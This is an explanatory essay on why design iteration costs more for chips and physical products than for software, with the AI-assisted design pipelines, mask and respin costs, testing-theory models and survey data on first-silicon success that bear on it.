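# AI-assisted development of hardware and software: why iteration costs more for chips and physical products

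## Why changing a chip costs more than changing software

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task by trial and error. It writes some code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Software companies now use agents for much of their programming. Engineers have also begun to combine agents with engineering tools in AI pipelines, which turn a requirement into a finished design with little or no human involvement. Some of these pipelines design hardware, particularly computer chips.

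Trial and error suits software because a failed attempt costs very little and developers can usually correct a released fault by sending out a new version. The same is true of a chip until it is manufactured, because it exists as files that engineers can revise much as they would revise a program. After manufacture, a correction can take millions of dollars and several months, and the chips that customers already own keep the fault. Most physical products have a similar point in their development, after which corrections become slow and expensive. How far an AI pipeline can work alone on hardware depends a good deal on what it can determine before that point.

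### A fault in a web service

An online shop's code should stop processing an order when the customer cancels it. Suppose a line is missing, so the code continues to the next step and charges the customer's card.

The developers learn of this from a complaint, or from a monitoring system that tracks refunds. They reproduce the fault on a test machine, add the line and run their automated tests. *Week 11 Part 1*, a chapter of course notes on AI and chip design by Janapa Reddi and Tschand, puts the basic cycle of fixing and recompiling a program at seconds. Release takes longer because careful developers first send the new version to a small share of users, compare its error rate with that of the old version, and widen the share in steps. If the error rate is worse, they roll back, which means directing users to the old version again. Many teams also put new behaviour behind a switch in the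 program's settings, so they can turn it off without another release.

Rolling back a program doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done. The shop still has to refund the cards, and if the fault had deleted records, someone would have to recover them from a backup. Programs on machines that rarely connect to a network also take longer to correct. Even so, the repair itself stays cheap, whether developers make it before release or long after.

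### The same fault in a chip

A processor can make much the same mistake. To save time, it starts the next instruction in memory before finishing the current one. If the current instruction turns out to be a jump to another part of the program, the processor has to cancel the instruction it started too early. If it fails to, it executes an instruction that the program should have skipped.

Development begins with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do. Designers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or SystemVerilog, to describe what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. Verification, which overlaps with this work, means checking by simulation, proof or prototype that the design meets the specification.

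A fault found in simulation can be fixed quickly. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an AI pipeline, built by their company Verkor, that ran into this same jump fault while designing a small processor. The pipeline ran test programs on a simulation of the processor and compared the results with those of Spike, a trusted program whose outputs show what a correct processor would do. The third value the processor stored was wrong. An agent searched the recorded signals and found that the jump had worked, but the instruction after it had also run and stored its own number. The pipeline corrected such faults and tested again. The whole design took 12 hours, so this repair must have taken less than that.

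Gaps in the specification are harder to catch because the tests are based on the same document. When the specification didn't limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, Verkor's design pipeline sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at jumps. When that limit was included, the pipeline measured the processor's average and met the limit.

Each check also becomes slower and more expensive as chips get larger. A simulation has to imitate every part of the circuit on every clock tick, and no simulation can cover all the possible states of a modern processor. Krishna and colleagues mention debugging recordings that run to hundreds of gigabytes, and cite a common estimate that verification accounts for over half of all spending on a chip.

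Next, software translates the RTL into logic gates from the manufacturer's library, a step called synthesis. Placement then gives every gate a position, and routing draws the wires between them. If engineers find the jump fault at this stage, the edit is as small as before, but the tools must repeat some of their work, and the extra gates can make a signal arrive late. At 3 gigahertz, a signal has 333 picoseconds to get from one register to the next. According to Janapa Reddi and Tschand, bringing every path within the limit can take months on a complex design. A late change can undo part of that work. Krishna and colleagues write that the last-minute RTL change is the most expensive and painful part of the process for human teams.

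Sign-off is the final set of checks and approvals. Engineers confirm that the chip meets its timing requirements at high and low temperatures, that it gets enough power, that the layout matches the intended circuit and that the factory can print it. The next step is tape-out, the release of the finished layout for manufacture as a GDSII file, which describes every shape on every layer. Until tape-out, the fault has used up working hours and computer time and delayed the project, but nothing has been manufactured that would have to be thrown away.

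After tape-out, the manufacturer makes a mask set, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers. Each mask set works for only one design, and the customer pays for it before the first chip exists. The most advanced chips need more than 60 layers, each with its own mask, according to *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, an article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. The factory then spends months printing the layers one after another on silicon wafers. Workers cut the finished wafers into chips, mount the chips in packages and send samples to the designers.

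Designers call these first samples A0. If A0 is good enough for production, the project has achieved first-silicon success. A processor with the jump fault would fail within minutes of being switched on, since nearly every program uses jumps, but it is first switched on months after tape-out. Fixing the fault then requires a respin, which means making new masks and manufacturing the chip again. SemiAnalysis estimates that each revision takes a few months. Intel's server chip Ice Lake needed six revisions. Engineers first powered it on in December 2018, and Intel launched it in April 2021. SemiWiki says a full respin delays launch by six to twelve months, but its article promotes a way to avoid respins, which gives SemiWiki some reason to quote a high figure.

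According to Nenni (2026), in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, Tan told investors that the first version of an Intel chip, A0, must go to production. Engineers who need a second version, B0, keep their jobs, but those who need more lose them.

A subtler fault can pass the first tests and enter volume production, where it appears on every wafer. TrendForce reported a price of roughly $30,000 for a wafer on a 2-nanometre process, so a thousand faulty wafers would cost about $30 million. A fault that passes every check and reaches manufactured or shipped units is called a bug escape. Once customers have the chips, the company must replace them, work around the fault or leave it in place, and the cost depends mainly on how many chips it has sold.

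### What masks, projects and waiting cost

Chip processes are named by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser generations. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a mask set for a 2-nanometre process above $30 million. The paper cites no source, and its authors' company has an interest in making chip design look expensive, but independent figures are of the same order. In 2022 SemiAnalysis expected mask sets at 3 nanometres to approach $40 million. Mask prices for a given process fall each year as production matures, according to AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Wafer Mask Costs*.

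Designers who want only a few samples can avoid paying for a whole set of masks by joining a shared run, in which several customers put their designs on the same masks and divide the bill. Europractice, a European service that arranges such runs, publishes prices and dates. The table compares mask prices from SemiAnalysis with the prices of the smallest orders at Europractice's standard rates for small designs. It also lists the waits in Europractice's *TSMC RUN SCHEDULE 2026* (2026), which covers ordinary shared runs at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

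| Process | Mask set for one design | Smallest order on a shared run | Tape-out to estimated shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | – | €14,054 for 6 mm² | 62 days |
| 65 nm | hundreds of thousands of dollars | €4,491 for 1 mm² | 73 days |
| 28 nm | over $1 million | €10,609 for 1 mm² | 82 days |
| 16 nm | – | €30,592 for 1 mm² | 88 days |
| 7 nm | over $10 million | – | 121 days |
| 3 nm | approaching $40 million | – | – |

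A mask set costs about a hundred times as much at 3 nanometres as at 65, but the wait only doubles from 130 down to 7 nanometres. The shipment dates are for small batches, and extra services such as wafer thinning add days. Estimates for a finished chip in normal production are longer. Janapa Reddi and Tschand give three to six months for fabrication. A 2025 Reuters report, carried in OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*, said a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months, unless the customer pays much more for speed.

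Shared runs also have fixed dates. For TSMC's April 2026 run at 7 nanometres, customers had to reserve by 23 December and deliver the final layout by 5 April. The schedule has six runs in the year at 16 nanometres but only one at 130 nanometres. A team that finds a fault in its 130-nanometre chip the week after tape-out therefore has a very long wait for the next run, even though manufacturing the chip takes a short time.

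Estimates for whole projects vary much more than those for masks. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, reports a higher figure from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. The main objection, which Shilov notes, is that the estimate assumes a fairly large chip from a company that owns no earlier designs and licenses none, and few companies are in that position. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the rule that verification takes over half the money, since $154 million is about a fifth of the total and under two-fifths of the total excluding software.

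The total is lower on older processes, but estimates differ on how much. *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022), published by the component vendor VBsemi, gives figures attributed to the chip company Marvell: $42.8 million at 28 nanometres, $249 million at 7 and $724 million at 2. SemiAnalysis had worked with several start-ups that completed 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software, which is between a fifth and a third of the Marvell figure. Numbers from actual projects deserve more weight here than a model of a typical one. The modelled estimates have also changed. IBS estimated $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip in 2018, according to ALLPCB, while the Marvell figure is $449 million.

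The design period may be shrinking too. OpenAI (2026) announced that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken an AI accelerator named Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's models speeding up parts of the work. That is half the shortest period in Verkor's range. It does not include the months in the factory.

### Four quantities in the cost of iteration

When people say that iteration is expensive in hardware, they may mean that each attempt costs a lot, that its result takes a long time to arrive, that no one can undo it, or that many units carry the fault. These problems often occur together, which is why one phrase covers them, but they don't always.

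Shared runs are the clearest example of a low price with a long wait. A student group can get a square millimetre of 65-nanometre silicon for about the price of a good laptop, but will still wait ten weeks to learn whether it works. IHP, a German research institute that runs its own small factory, offers open-source designs a place on 130-nanometre wafers for €1,000 to €1,500 per square millimetre, with a turnaround of six to eight months. An agent that learns from its failures could afford many such attempts but would get perhaps two results a year. The situation is nearly reversed before tape-out, when results take minutes or hours and the expense is computing time. AI can lower that expense and shorten the design work, but it does little to shorten the months a factory spends depositing and etching layers.

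Reversibility is a separate matter. A company that tapes out a faulty chip cannot recover what it spent on the first mask set, even if it can afford a second, whereas the online shop can restore its old program completely. But a software fault can still have irreversible effects, even when the code is easy to fix. The shop could not undo a leak of its customers' addresses, however little the faulty release cost.

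Making more units of a chip spreads the cost of its masks, though it also makes a fault worse if it reaches customers. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, pointed out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that there are only 19 B-2 bombers in the world, so new electronics for the whole fleet need 19 chips plus replacements. A $30 million mask set would come to about $1.6 million per aircraft. At 28 nanometres, where a set costs a little over $1 million, it would be about $55,000. For a phone chip that sells in the tens of millions, the masks cost a few dollars or less per phone, and the company worries about the delay and the phones already sold.

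### Repairs after tape-out

Computers whose chips have known faults remain useful because the faults seldom matter or because engineers have found a way around them. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on processor verification, reports that Intel and AMD have together listed more than 2,600 faults in their processors. One, in Intel's 12th-generation chips, can make the processor save a wrong pointer in the floating-point unit under rare conditions. Another, in AMD's Zen 3 family, can make the processor miss a debugging signal. Janapa Reddi and Tschand describe the worst case when they tell their students that a critical bug in silicon means starting over, and so do Krishna and colleagues when they say that nobody can fix a chip by pushing a patch.

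Processors from Intel and AMD carry out their more complex instructions as short internal programs called microcode, which sits in permanent memory on the chip. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) explains how manufacturers correct it. The computer's firmware or operating system loads a patch into a separate memory inside the processor, which has room for only a little code. This memory empties when the power goes off, so the computer has to load the patch again each time it starts. The patch contains triggers, and when the processor reaches an instruction that matches one, it runs the patch in place of the permanent microcode.

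Microcode patches reach only part of the chip. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) argues that they can alter a handful of instructions and treat the symptom without repairing the faulty circuit, and that they often slow the chip considerably. They probably could not fix the jump fault, because the cancelling logic is fixed wiring and a plain jump does not normally pass through microcode. After the Spectre and Meltdown weaknesses were disclosed, engineers also spent months writing patches by hand, according to *From Silicon to Boot Code* (2026). The same paper treats firmware, the code that prepares a computer before its operating system loads, as the only layer where software workarounds are still possible once a chip exists.

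That is a little too strong, as the jump fault shows. Suppose the processor wrongly runs exactly one instruction after each jump. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions, could then put a "do nothing" instruction after every jump, so that the error would do no harm. Programs would become somewhat larger and slower, and every existing program would have to be recompiled. This might be acceptable for a chip inside a washing machine, where the manufacturer writes all the code, but a chip for general sale could hardly be sold on those terms.

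Designers also build switches into many chips. These are settings that firmware can change at start-up to turn off a feature that might prove faulty. If the processor had a switch that made it wait at each jump until it knew where to go next, the unwanted instruction would never start. The chip would be somewhat slower, but owners could keep using it. A switch helps only if designers suspected before tape-out that the feature might be faulty.

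Other preparations make the next version cheaper but don't help the chips already made. The lowest layers of a chip form its transistors, and the metal layers above them form the wires. Engineers can change any layer until the masks are made, but after that they try to leave most layers alone, according to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. To make this easier, they scatter unused gates, called spare cells, across the layout. *Novel Spare Cell Architecture* (Kumar, Saxena and colleagues, 2013) describes these gates as having their inputs tied off and their outputs unconnected. When a repair needs an extra gate, engineers wire in a spare one by changing the metal layers. The jump fault is a good candidate for this kind of repair if the fix takes only a few gates and there are spares nearby.

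How much this saves is disputed. *Metal ECO flow*, an anonymous tutorial from Eternal Learning, says that a metal-only change usually remakes two to four masks, where a full respin may need around 100. A metal-only change can also be quicker, because the factory may have held back some wafers with finished transistors and no metal. Commenters on the SemiAnalysis article disagreed about advanced processes. One argued that a respin costs a minor fraction of the first mask set, because nearly all of the pattern stays the same. Another replied that a respin on these processes usually replaces the transistor layers and the finest metal layers too, so its mask cost approaches that of a new set. The comments are weak evidence, though the second is consistent with the article, which says that new revisions generally need masks for the critical layers.

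An FPGA avoids the problem because its logic can be reprogrammed after manufacture. Engineers load the design into the chip as a file, and if they find the jump fault they load a corrected file. Many teams try a design on FPGAs before paying for masks, which lets them run far more tests than simulation allows. A company can also sell the product with the FPGA inside and update it in the field. However, an FPGA is slower, larger and uses more power than an ASIC, a chip made for one purpose with fixed circuits. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, an encryption circuit handled more than 100 gigabits per second on an FPGA and more than 400 in a layout for a 7-nanometre process, with the design adapted to each. An ASIC can also include a small block of programmable logic, which SemiWiki recommends for correcting faults and following new standards. A fault elsewhere, in the fixed circuits, may still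 force a respin.

### Moulds, tooling and certification

Other physical products also become expensive to change during development, though at a different step. The designer of a plastic case can revise the drawing freely and print trial copies in an afternoon, but volume production usually needs a steel mould cut for that one shape. The mould is like a chip's mask set, except that a toolmaker can alter it to some extent. Removing steel, which makes the plastic part thicker, is fairly easy, while adding steel requires welding or a new insert. Experienced designers therefore make a part slightly too thin at first where they are unsure of a dimension, much as chip designers include spare cells to make later changes easier.

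Assembly lines also tie a manufacturer to a design, because it has fixtures that hold one version of a part and stocks of components bought for that version. Certification can add a delay separate from manufacturing. Approval for electrical safety or radio interference covers the design that the laboratory tested, so a product with a new power supply or a moved antenna may need more tests, even if an engineer can make the change in ten minutes. Software inside a regulated product can be delayed in the same way. The manufacturer may first have to show that the corrected product is still safe, even if it could send the correction to every unit overnight.

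## What the theory of testing says about how often to build

Every test of an unfinished design costs money, and so does every fault left in the design while engineers build on it. Around 2000, several researchers in management science wrote equations for this trade-off. They had crash-test cars and drug candidates in mind, but the same equations can be used to work out what happens when AI makes one kind of test much cheaper and leaves another as expensive as before.

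### How many tests to run

Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, treat testing as spending money to learn about technical problems and customers' needs. In the simple form of their model, the best number of tests is the square root of the ratio of the avoidable cost to the cost of one test. They compare this to the economic order quantity, a formula for how much stock a business should order at a time. That formula balances the delivery charge on each order against the cost of storing larger orders.

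A short calculation gives the same rule if "avoidable cost" means the redesign bill of a project that tests only once, at the end. Call this bill A. Suppose faults enter the design at a steady rate, and each becomes more expensive to repair the longer it stays, because other work comes to depend on it. With two evenly spaced tests instead of one, the average fault stays half as long, so redesign costs A/2. With n tests it costs A/n. If each test costs c, the total is

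C(n) = c·n + A/n

One more test adds c to the total. It also lowers the redesign bill from A/n to A/(n + 1), a saving of roughly A/n² when n is large. More testing pays as long as A/n² is greater than c. The best number is therefore where the two are equal:

n = √(A/c)

At that point the project spends as much on testing as on redesign. The table shows the calculation for an avoidable cost of $40 million. All its numbers are illustrative.

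| Kind of test | Cost of one test | Best number of tests | Spending on tests | Remaining redesign cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $400 | 316 | $0.13 million | $0.13 million |
| Prototype round | $40,000 | 32 | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Manufacturing run | $40 million | 1 | $40 million | $40 million |

Each row assumes that the project uses only that kind of test and that the test can find every fault. A real project uses all three, and a prototype can't save redesign costs that simulation has already removed, so the rows can't simply be combined into a testing plan.

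If AI cut the cost of a simulation tenfold, to $40, the best number of simulations would rise to 1,000, only about 3.2 times as many (the square root of ten). The benefit shrinks quickly because each extra simulation finds faults only slightly earlier than the next one would have. Total spending on simulation would fall from about $126,000 to $40,000.

The project should still plan only one manufacturing run, even though an AI agent can try a thousand versions of its RTL. A second planned run would add $40 million and save $20 million, so it would make sense only if a run cost less than $20 million. Better simulation, if anything, weakens the case for a second run, because it leaves fewer faults for manufacturing to reveal.

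### A few accurate tests or many rough ones

Rough tests are usually cheaper, so a team can afford more of them. In Thomke and Bell's analysis, whether the team should run more of them depends on how much the tests overlap. If each test refines the one before, managers should spend their money on a few accurate tests. If the tests find problems independently of one another, a larger number of rougher tests may work better.

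Suppose a rough test costs $10,000 and finds half of the faults, while an accurate test costs $40,000 and finds 90%. Four rough tests cost the same as one accurate test. If the rough tests are independent, each finds half of the faults the previous ones missed, and together they find 94%. If all four find the same faults, together they find only 50%.

In chip verification, some checks complement each other and others overlap. A simulation of the logic and an analysis of signal timing look for different faults, so neither replaces the other. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) notes that meeting a clock period does little to show whether a circuit has processed a transaction twice. Running the same test programs on a slightly more detailed simulation mostly repeats earlier work. Several AI agents reviewing the same code may also overlap more than they appear to, since they can share a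 mistake.

Accuracy here includes how closely the test resembles real use. Bohn and Lapré's *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* describes how factories at the steel-wire manufacturer Bekaert sometimes used results from a central research laboratory. On average, these results slowed the factories' learning because the small laboratory set-ups were too different from full production. Bekaert instead did most of its experiments on a special production line inside its home factory. The square-root formula leaves out the possibility that cheap experiments in the wrong conditions can be worse than none.

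### Testing in parallel or in sequence

The formula also has no term for waiting. Suppose a manufacturing run costs $5,000, roughly what Europractice charges for its smallest 65-nanometre order. With the same $40 million of avoidable cost, the formula puts the best number of runs at 89. Those runs would take 17 years if they were done one after another at ten weeks each.

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) also accounts for waiting time. A team has N candidate designs, of which exactly one is right. Each test costs c and shows for certain whether a candidate is right. Each round also causes a delay that costs w, however many candidates it includes. The team can test all the candidates in a single round, which is quick, but it may pay for tests it doesn't need. It can also test one at a time, starting with the most likely and stopping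 when it finds the right one, or test in batches.

The best choice depends on the ratio of c to w. If c/w is at most 1/N, the team should test everything at once. If c/w is greater than (N + 1)/2, it should test one at a time. In between, the model first gives a number

m = ½ + √(¼ + 2Nc/w), rounded down,

and the team should plan m − 1 batches, with the likeliest candidates in the earliest. The next table applies this to 12 equally likely candidates, again with illustrative numbers. The costs are averages, because a team that tests in stages may find the right design early or late.

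| Cost of one test | Cost of waiting for one round | All 12 at once | One at a time | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $400,000 | $460,000 | $2.6 million | All at once |
| $40,000 | $80,000 | $560,000 | $780,000 | Batches of 6, 4 and 2, for $467,000 |
| $40 million | $5 million | $485 million | $293 million | One at a time |

Slow results favour parallel testing only when each test is cheap compared with the cost of the delay. A small chip on a shared run is like the top row, since samples are cheap but slow to arrive, so the team should put several variants of its design on the same run. A leading-edge chip with its own masks is like the bottom row. Its results are also slow, but building all 12 versions together would make sense only if a round of waiting cost at least $480 million.

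Chip factories already work this way when they improve their own processes. According to Bohn and Lapré, an experiment there generally takes more than a month even when its wafers go to the front of every queue, so one factory could have 50 experiments in progress at a time. Engineers also try to shorten the wait by measuring results before the wafers are finished. In one of Bohn and Lapré's examples, they want to test a change to the tenth of a chip's 30 layers, each of which takes two days. The result takes 42 days if they finish the wafers, but only a few days if they can measure the effect right after the tenth layer. To rely on the early measurement, they must be confident that no later step interacts with the change.

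*Integrating physical and virtual testing to improve confidence in product design* reports that long procurement times and lengthy physical tests can force companies to start redesigning before the results arrive. This lets them meet the deadline but leaves them less confident in the design.

New technology can encourage running more tests at once or more tests in sequence, depending on whether it makes them cheaper or faster. Loch and colleagues' example of cheaper tests is drug discovery, where companies went from making and testing perhaps 5 to 10 compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands. Their example of faster tests is car design, where computer simulation cut the wait for some results to almost nothing. Engineers could then run one test after another and learn from each, which Loch and colleagues call "fast-sequential" testing.

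AI agents can run tests both in parallel and one after another. A company can start ten copies of an agent without hiring anyone, and a single agent can run many short simulations in a night. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents practised a toast-making task and then submitted a program, which the researchers tried in 32 new scenes. Four agents working in parallel and sharing their files scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours. One agent that was allowed more attempts scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours. This was a single task, and part of the difference in score may be luck, but the saving in time is what the theory would predict.

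Agents can also combine the two approaches, much as in the middle row of the table. *CHICO-Agent* (2026) describes a system for designing products that contain several small chips in one package. A lead agent assigns each of several other agents a region of the possible designs to explore by simulation, then merges their findings and plans the next round. *AHD Agent* (2026) compares two ways to spend a larger testing budget on designing search methods. One long session lets the agent build on what it has learned, while five short parallel sessions protect against one session going badly.

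More attempts eventually add little. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026), agents searched for good processor designs over 12 turns and could evaluate up to 300 candidates in each. Most of the improvement came in the early turns. Wang also warns that agents can produce more variants than the synthesis tools, proof tools and engineers can examine. Fewer changes can then be accepted, even though there are more candidates.

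It's less clear what a team should do when its tests are unreliable. The 1999 draft of Loch and colleagues' paper concludes that imperfect tests make parallel testing more attractive, because a rough test removes less uncertainty, so a team needs more rounds and loses more time waiting. But the published version, by Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), concludes that imperfect tests make parallel testing less attractive. The published result should take precedence, but because the conclusion reversed between versions, it is a weak basis for deciding how many agents should run rough simulations at once.

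In both versions, modular designs, whose parts work independently, are cheaper to test. Loch and colleagues illustrate this with Herbert Simon's example of a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who learns something only when all ten dials are right has 100 to the power of 10 combinations to search. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500 tries on average. A chip with well-separated blocks is more like the safe that clicks, unless a fault involves several blocks together.

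### When to stop checking and release

A team that is nearly ready for tape-out has a narrower decision to make, namely whether one more round of verification is worth its cost. It should keep verifying as long as

(fall in the probability of a fault) × (loss from a fault) > cost of the extra checking

The cost of checking should include the delay as well as engineers and computers. Suppose one more round of checking would reduce the probability of a serious fault from 10% to 8%. If the fault would cost $100 million, as it might in a chip, that round is worth $2 million. If it would cost $50,000, as it might in a web service that developers can quickly roll back, the same round is worth $1,000. The chip team should therefore do far more checking than the web team, even if their designs start out equally good.

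Microsoft has tried a similar rule on software. *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (2015) presents a system called THEO, which skips a test when running it would probably cost more than skipping it. In a replay of past development periods for three major Microsoft products, THEO would have halved the number of test runs and saved millions of dollars a year while maintaining quality. That saving depends on fixing missed faults at a moderate cost. Faults in a chip cost far more to fix, so the same rule would skip far fewer tests there.

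The rule also implies that a company should do more verification if AI makes it cheaper. In the same example, suppose each round removes a fifth of the remaining fault probability, so that it falls from 10% to 8%, then 6.4%, then about 5.1%. If a fault would cost $100 million, these three rounds are worth $2 million, $1.6 million and $1.28 million. At $1.5 million a round, the team should stop after two, leaving a 6.4% chance of a fault. If AI cuts the price to $150,000, the team should continue for 12 rounds, which reduces the chance to about 0.7% and total spending on verification from $3 million to $1.8 million.

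Ten further rounds cost $1.5 million and reduce the expected loss by $5.7 million, so with these numbers a company does better to run them than to keep the old number of rounds and take the whole saving as profit. This assumes that each round finds a fifth of what remains. If the later rounds only repeat the earlier ones, the team pays for them and the probability hardly changes.

### How much faster the whole project becomes

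Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole project when AI shortens the design work but not the months in the factory. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 for computers with several processors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents. If a share p of the work becomes N times faster and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

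An illustrative chip project takes 24 months to design and 6 months to manufacture and test. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, design takes 2.4 months and the whole project takes 8.4 months instead of 30, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI designed the chip instantly, the project would still take 6 months, which is only 5 times faster.

Respins reduce the gain further. If the project needs two of them, at 6 months each, it goes from 42 months to 20.4, which is about 2.1 times faster. This assumes that the AI pipeline needs as many respins as the human team did, and the result depends heavily on that assumption:

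| Before AI | With design ten times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No respins, 30 months | No respins, 8.4 months | 3.6 |
| Two respins, 42 months | Two respins, 20.4 months | 2.1 |
| No respins, 30 months | Two respins, 20.4 months | 1.5 |
| Two respins, 42 months | No respins, 8.4 months | 5.0 |

A pipeline that designs quickly but causes two respins loses most of its advantage. When design takes 2.4 months, a 6-month respin lasts two and a half times as long as the design stage. The team could double the design stage to 4.8 months, use the extra time for verification, and still finish sooner on average if this lowered the chance of a respin by more than 40 percentage points. Before AI, doubling a 24-month design stage to avoid a 6-month respin would have made the project 18 months longer.

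Claims about AI in chip design often concern only one part of the work. Wang mentions that Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, has reported a speed-up of as much as 50 times in one workflow that ends with validated RTL. If that workflow took up half of a 30-month project and nothing else changed, the project would still take more than 15 months. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) makes the same point about biology, where an AI agent can design an antibody fragment rapidly but the whole project may not get much shorter.

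Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Under Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions as a counterpoint, people with faster tools can take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. A chip company could design three products while the factory makes a fourth. Each product would still take months to manufacture, but the company would release more of them.

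### How far the assumptions hold

These models require an estimate of what faults cost, and companies often don't have a good one. Albin (2016), in *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, describes trying to estimate the verification cost of a large chip at Oracle Labs. Many presentations and websites had charts showing the cost of fixing a fault rising steeply at each stage of development, often with no source. Albin credits people in software, such as the blogger Graham Lee, with tracing them to a chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book on software economics, which drew mainly on 1970s software projects at companies such as IBM and GTE. The data did not come from hardware projects, and the charts generally didn't define what counted as a cost. Albin still thought late fixes cost more, because real projects seemed to follow a similar trend.

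Even in software the increase varies a great deal. Albin quotes a 2001 article in which Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that the cost rises by a factor of about 5, not 100, for small, noncritical systems. Modest errors of this kind have a limited effect under the square-root formula. If a team's estimate of A is four times too high, it runs twice as many tests as it should and its total cost is 25% above the minimum. If the estimate is 20 times too high, which is the gap between 5 and 100, the total is about 2.3 times the minimum. The release rule is more sensitive to such errors, because an estimated loss that is 20 times too high makes every round of checking look 20 times as valuable.

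The cost of a test can also change during a project. Wang points out that a one-line edit to a widely used control signal may shift the placement and timing of much of the chip, so engineers have to repeat checks they had finished. A long rewrite of one block may leave most earlier checks valid. A company that prices a test at $400 may need hundreds of tests to check one small change properly. The National Academies of the United States similarly note that the inputs to formal methods for weighing test results against costs are often difficult to estimate.

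A more serious difficulty is that the tests can't detect some faults. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput" in a circuit, which could mean one transfer in every clock cycle, a certain average under uneven traffic, or a limit on delay. An AI assistant may choose the wrong meaning, write the circuit to match, and then write tests that check for that same meaning, so the faulty chip passes them all.

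Suppose 4 percentage points of the 10% fault probability come from misunderstandings like this. Simulation against the same specification can't reduce the probability below 4%, however cheap it becomes, so a $100 million fault still carries an expected loss of $4 million. The company needs a different kind of test, such as running the customer's own software on an FPGA version of the design. Thomke and Bell's point about overlap applies here too, because a thousand simulations based on the same misunderstanding find no more of these faults than one does.

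The release rule also requires an estimate of the loss in money. Albin lists missed market windows, legal liability for safety or security defects, damage to reputation, and the engineers' time. A company can count the engineers' hours fairly well, but the other three are mostly guesses. Even when the estimate is right, the average loss can mislead. A large company with many products can treat a 2% chance of losing $100 million as a $2 million expense, but a start-up with $50 million in the bank would go bankrupt if the loss occurred. If a fault could injure people, the company's own loss leaves out much of the harm, and many people would object to putting a price on that harm at all.

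Bohn and Lapré write that no theory of optimal experimentation exists outside very stylised models. The models above can show which quantities matter and the direction of their effects, but not their values. For example, someone has to estimate the 10% in the release rule. An experienced team can base that estimate on how many of its earlier chips needed a respin. A new AI pipeline has no such history, and passing every test gives little information about faults the tests could not find. Theory also cannot settle whether such a pipeline would need more or fewer respins than a human team. In the Amdahl calculation, that difference determined whether a project was 1.5 or 5 times faster.

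## What surveys and comparisons of real projects show

The longest record of how often human teams need respins is a series of surveys that goes back to 2007. Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, pays Wilson Research Group to ask engineers about their projects. The surveys cover both FPGA projects and what Siemens calls IC/ASIC projects, which develop ASICs and other chips with fixed circuits.

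### How often the first version works

For about twenty years, roughly 30% of fixed-chip projects achieved first-silicon success. Siemens (2017) reported 33% for the 2016 survey, and Siemens' *Part 12* (2021) 32% for 2020. Designs grew more complex in those years without needing more rounds of manufacture. The figure then fell to 24% in 2022, which a later post in the same series, also titled *Part 12*, described as the lowest in two decades. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* put it at 14% in 2024, and in 2026 it was 5%.

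Other results also got worse. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reported that 75% of fixed-chip projects were behind schedule in 2024. Siemens' *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* found that 87% of FPGA projects had let at least one non-trivial bug into production, and by 2026 Siemens reported 98% of those who answered the question.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Fixed-chip projects behind schedule | FPGA projects with a non-trivial bug escape |
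|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33% | – | 78% |
| 2020 | 32% | 68% | – |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | – |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% | 87% |
| 2026 | 5% | "most" (both groups) | 98% |

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 qualified participants, 320 working on fixed chips and 284 on FPGAs. Five per cent of the fixed-chip group is 16 people. If the sample were random, the true figure would probably be between about 3% and 7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 14.4% two years earlier.

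The change looks smaller when measured by failures. The share of projects that needed at least one respin rose from 68% in 2020 to 95% in 2026. If each of those projects needed exactly one respin, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.95 respins per project. At six months per respin, that adds about a month and a half to the average project.

The true averages are higher, because some projects need several respins. Harry Foster, who runs the surveys, writes in Siemens' blog post on the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, that the overwhelming majority of participants reported multiple spins before production. A spin is one round of manufacture, so a project with one respin has had two spins, and his statement adds little to the 5% figure. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, discussing the 2024 survey in Semiconductor Engineering, said that half of projects do a second round and that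 some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

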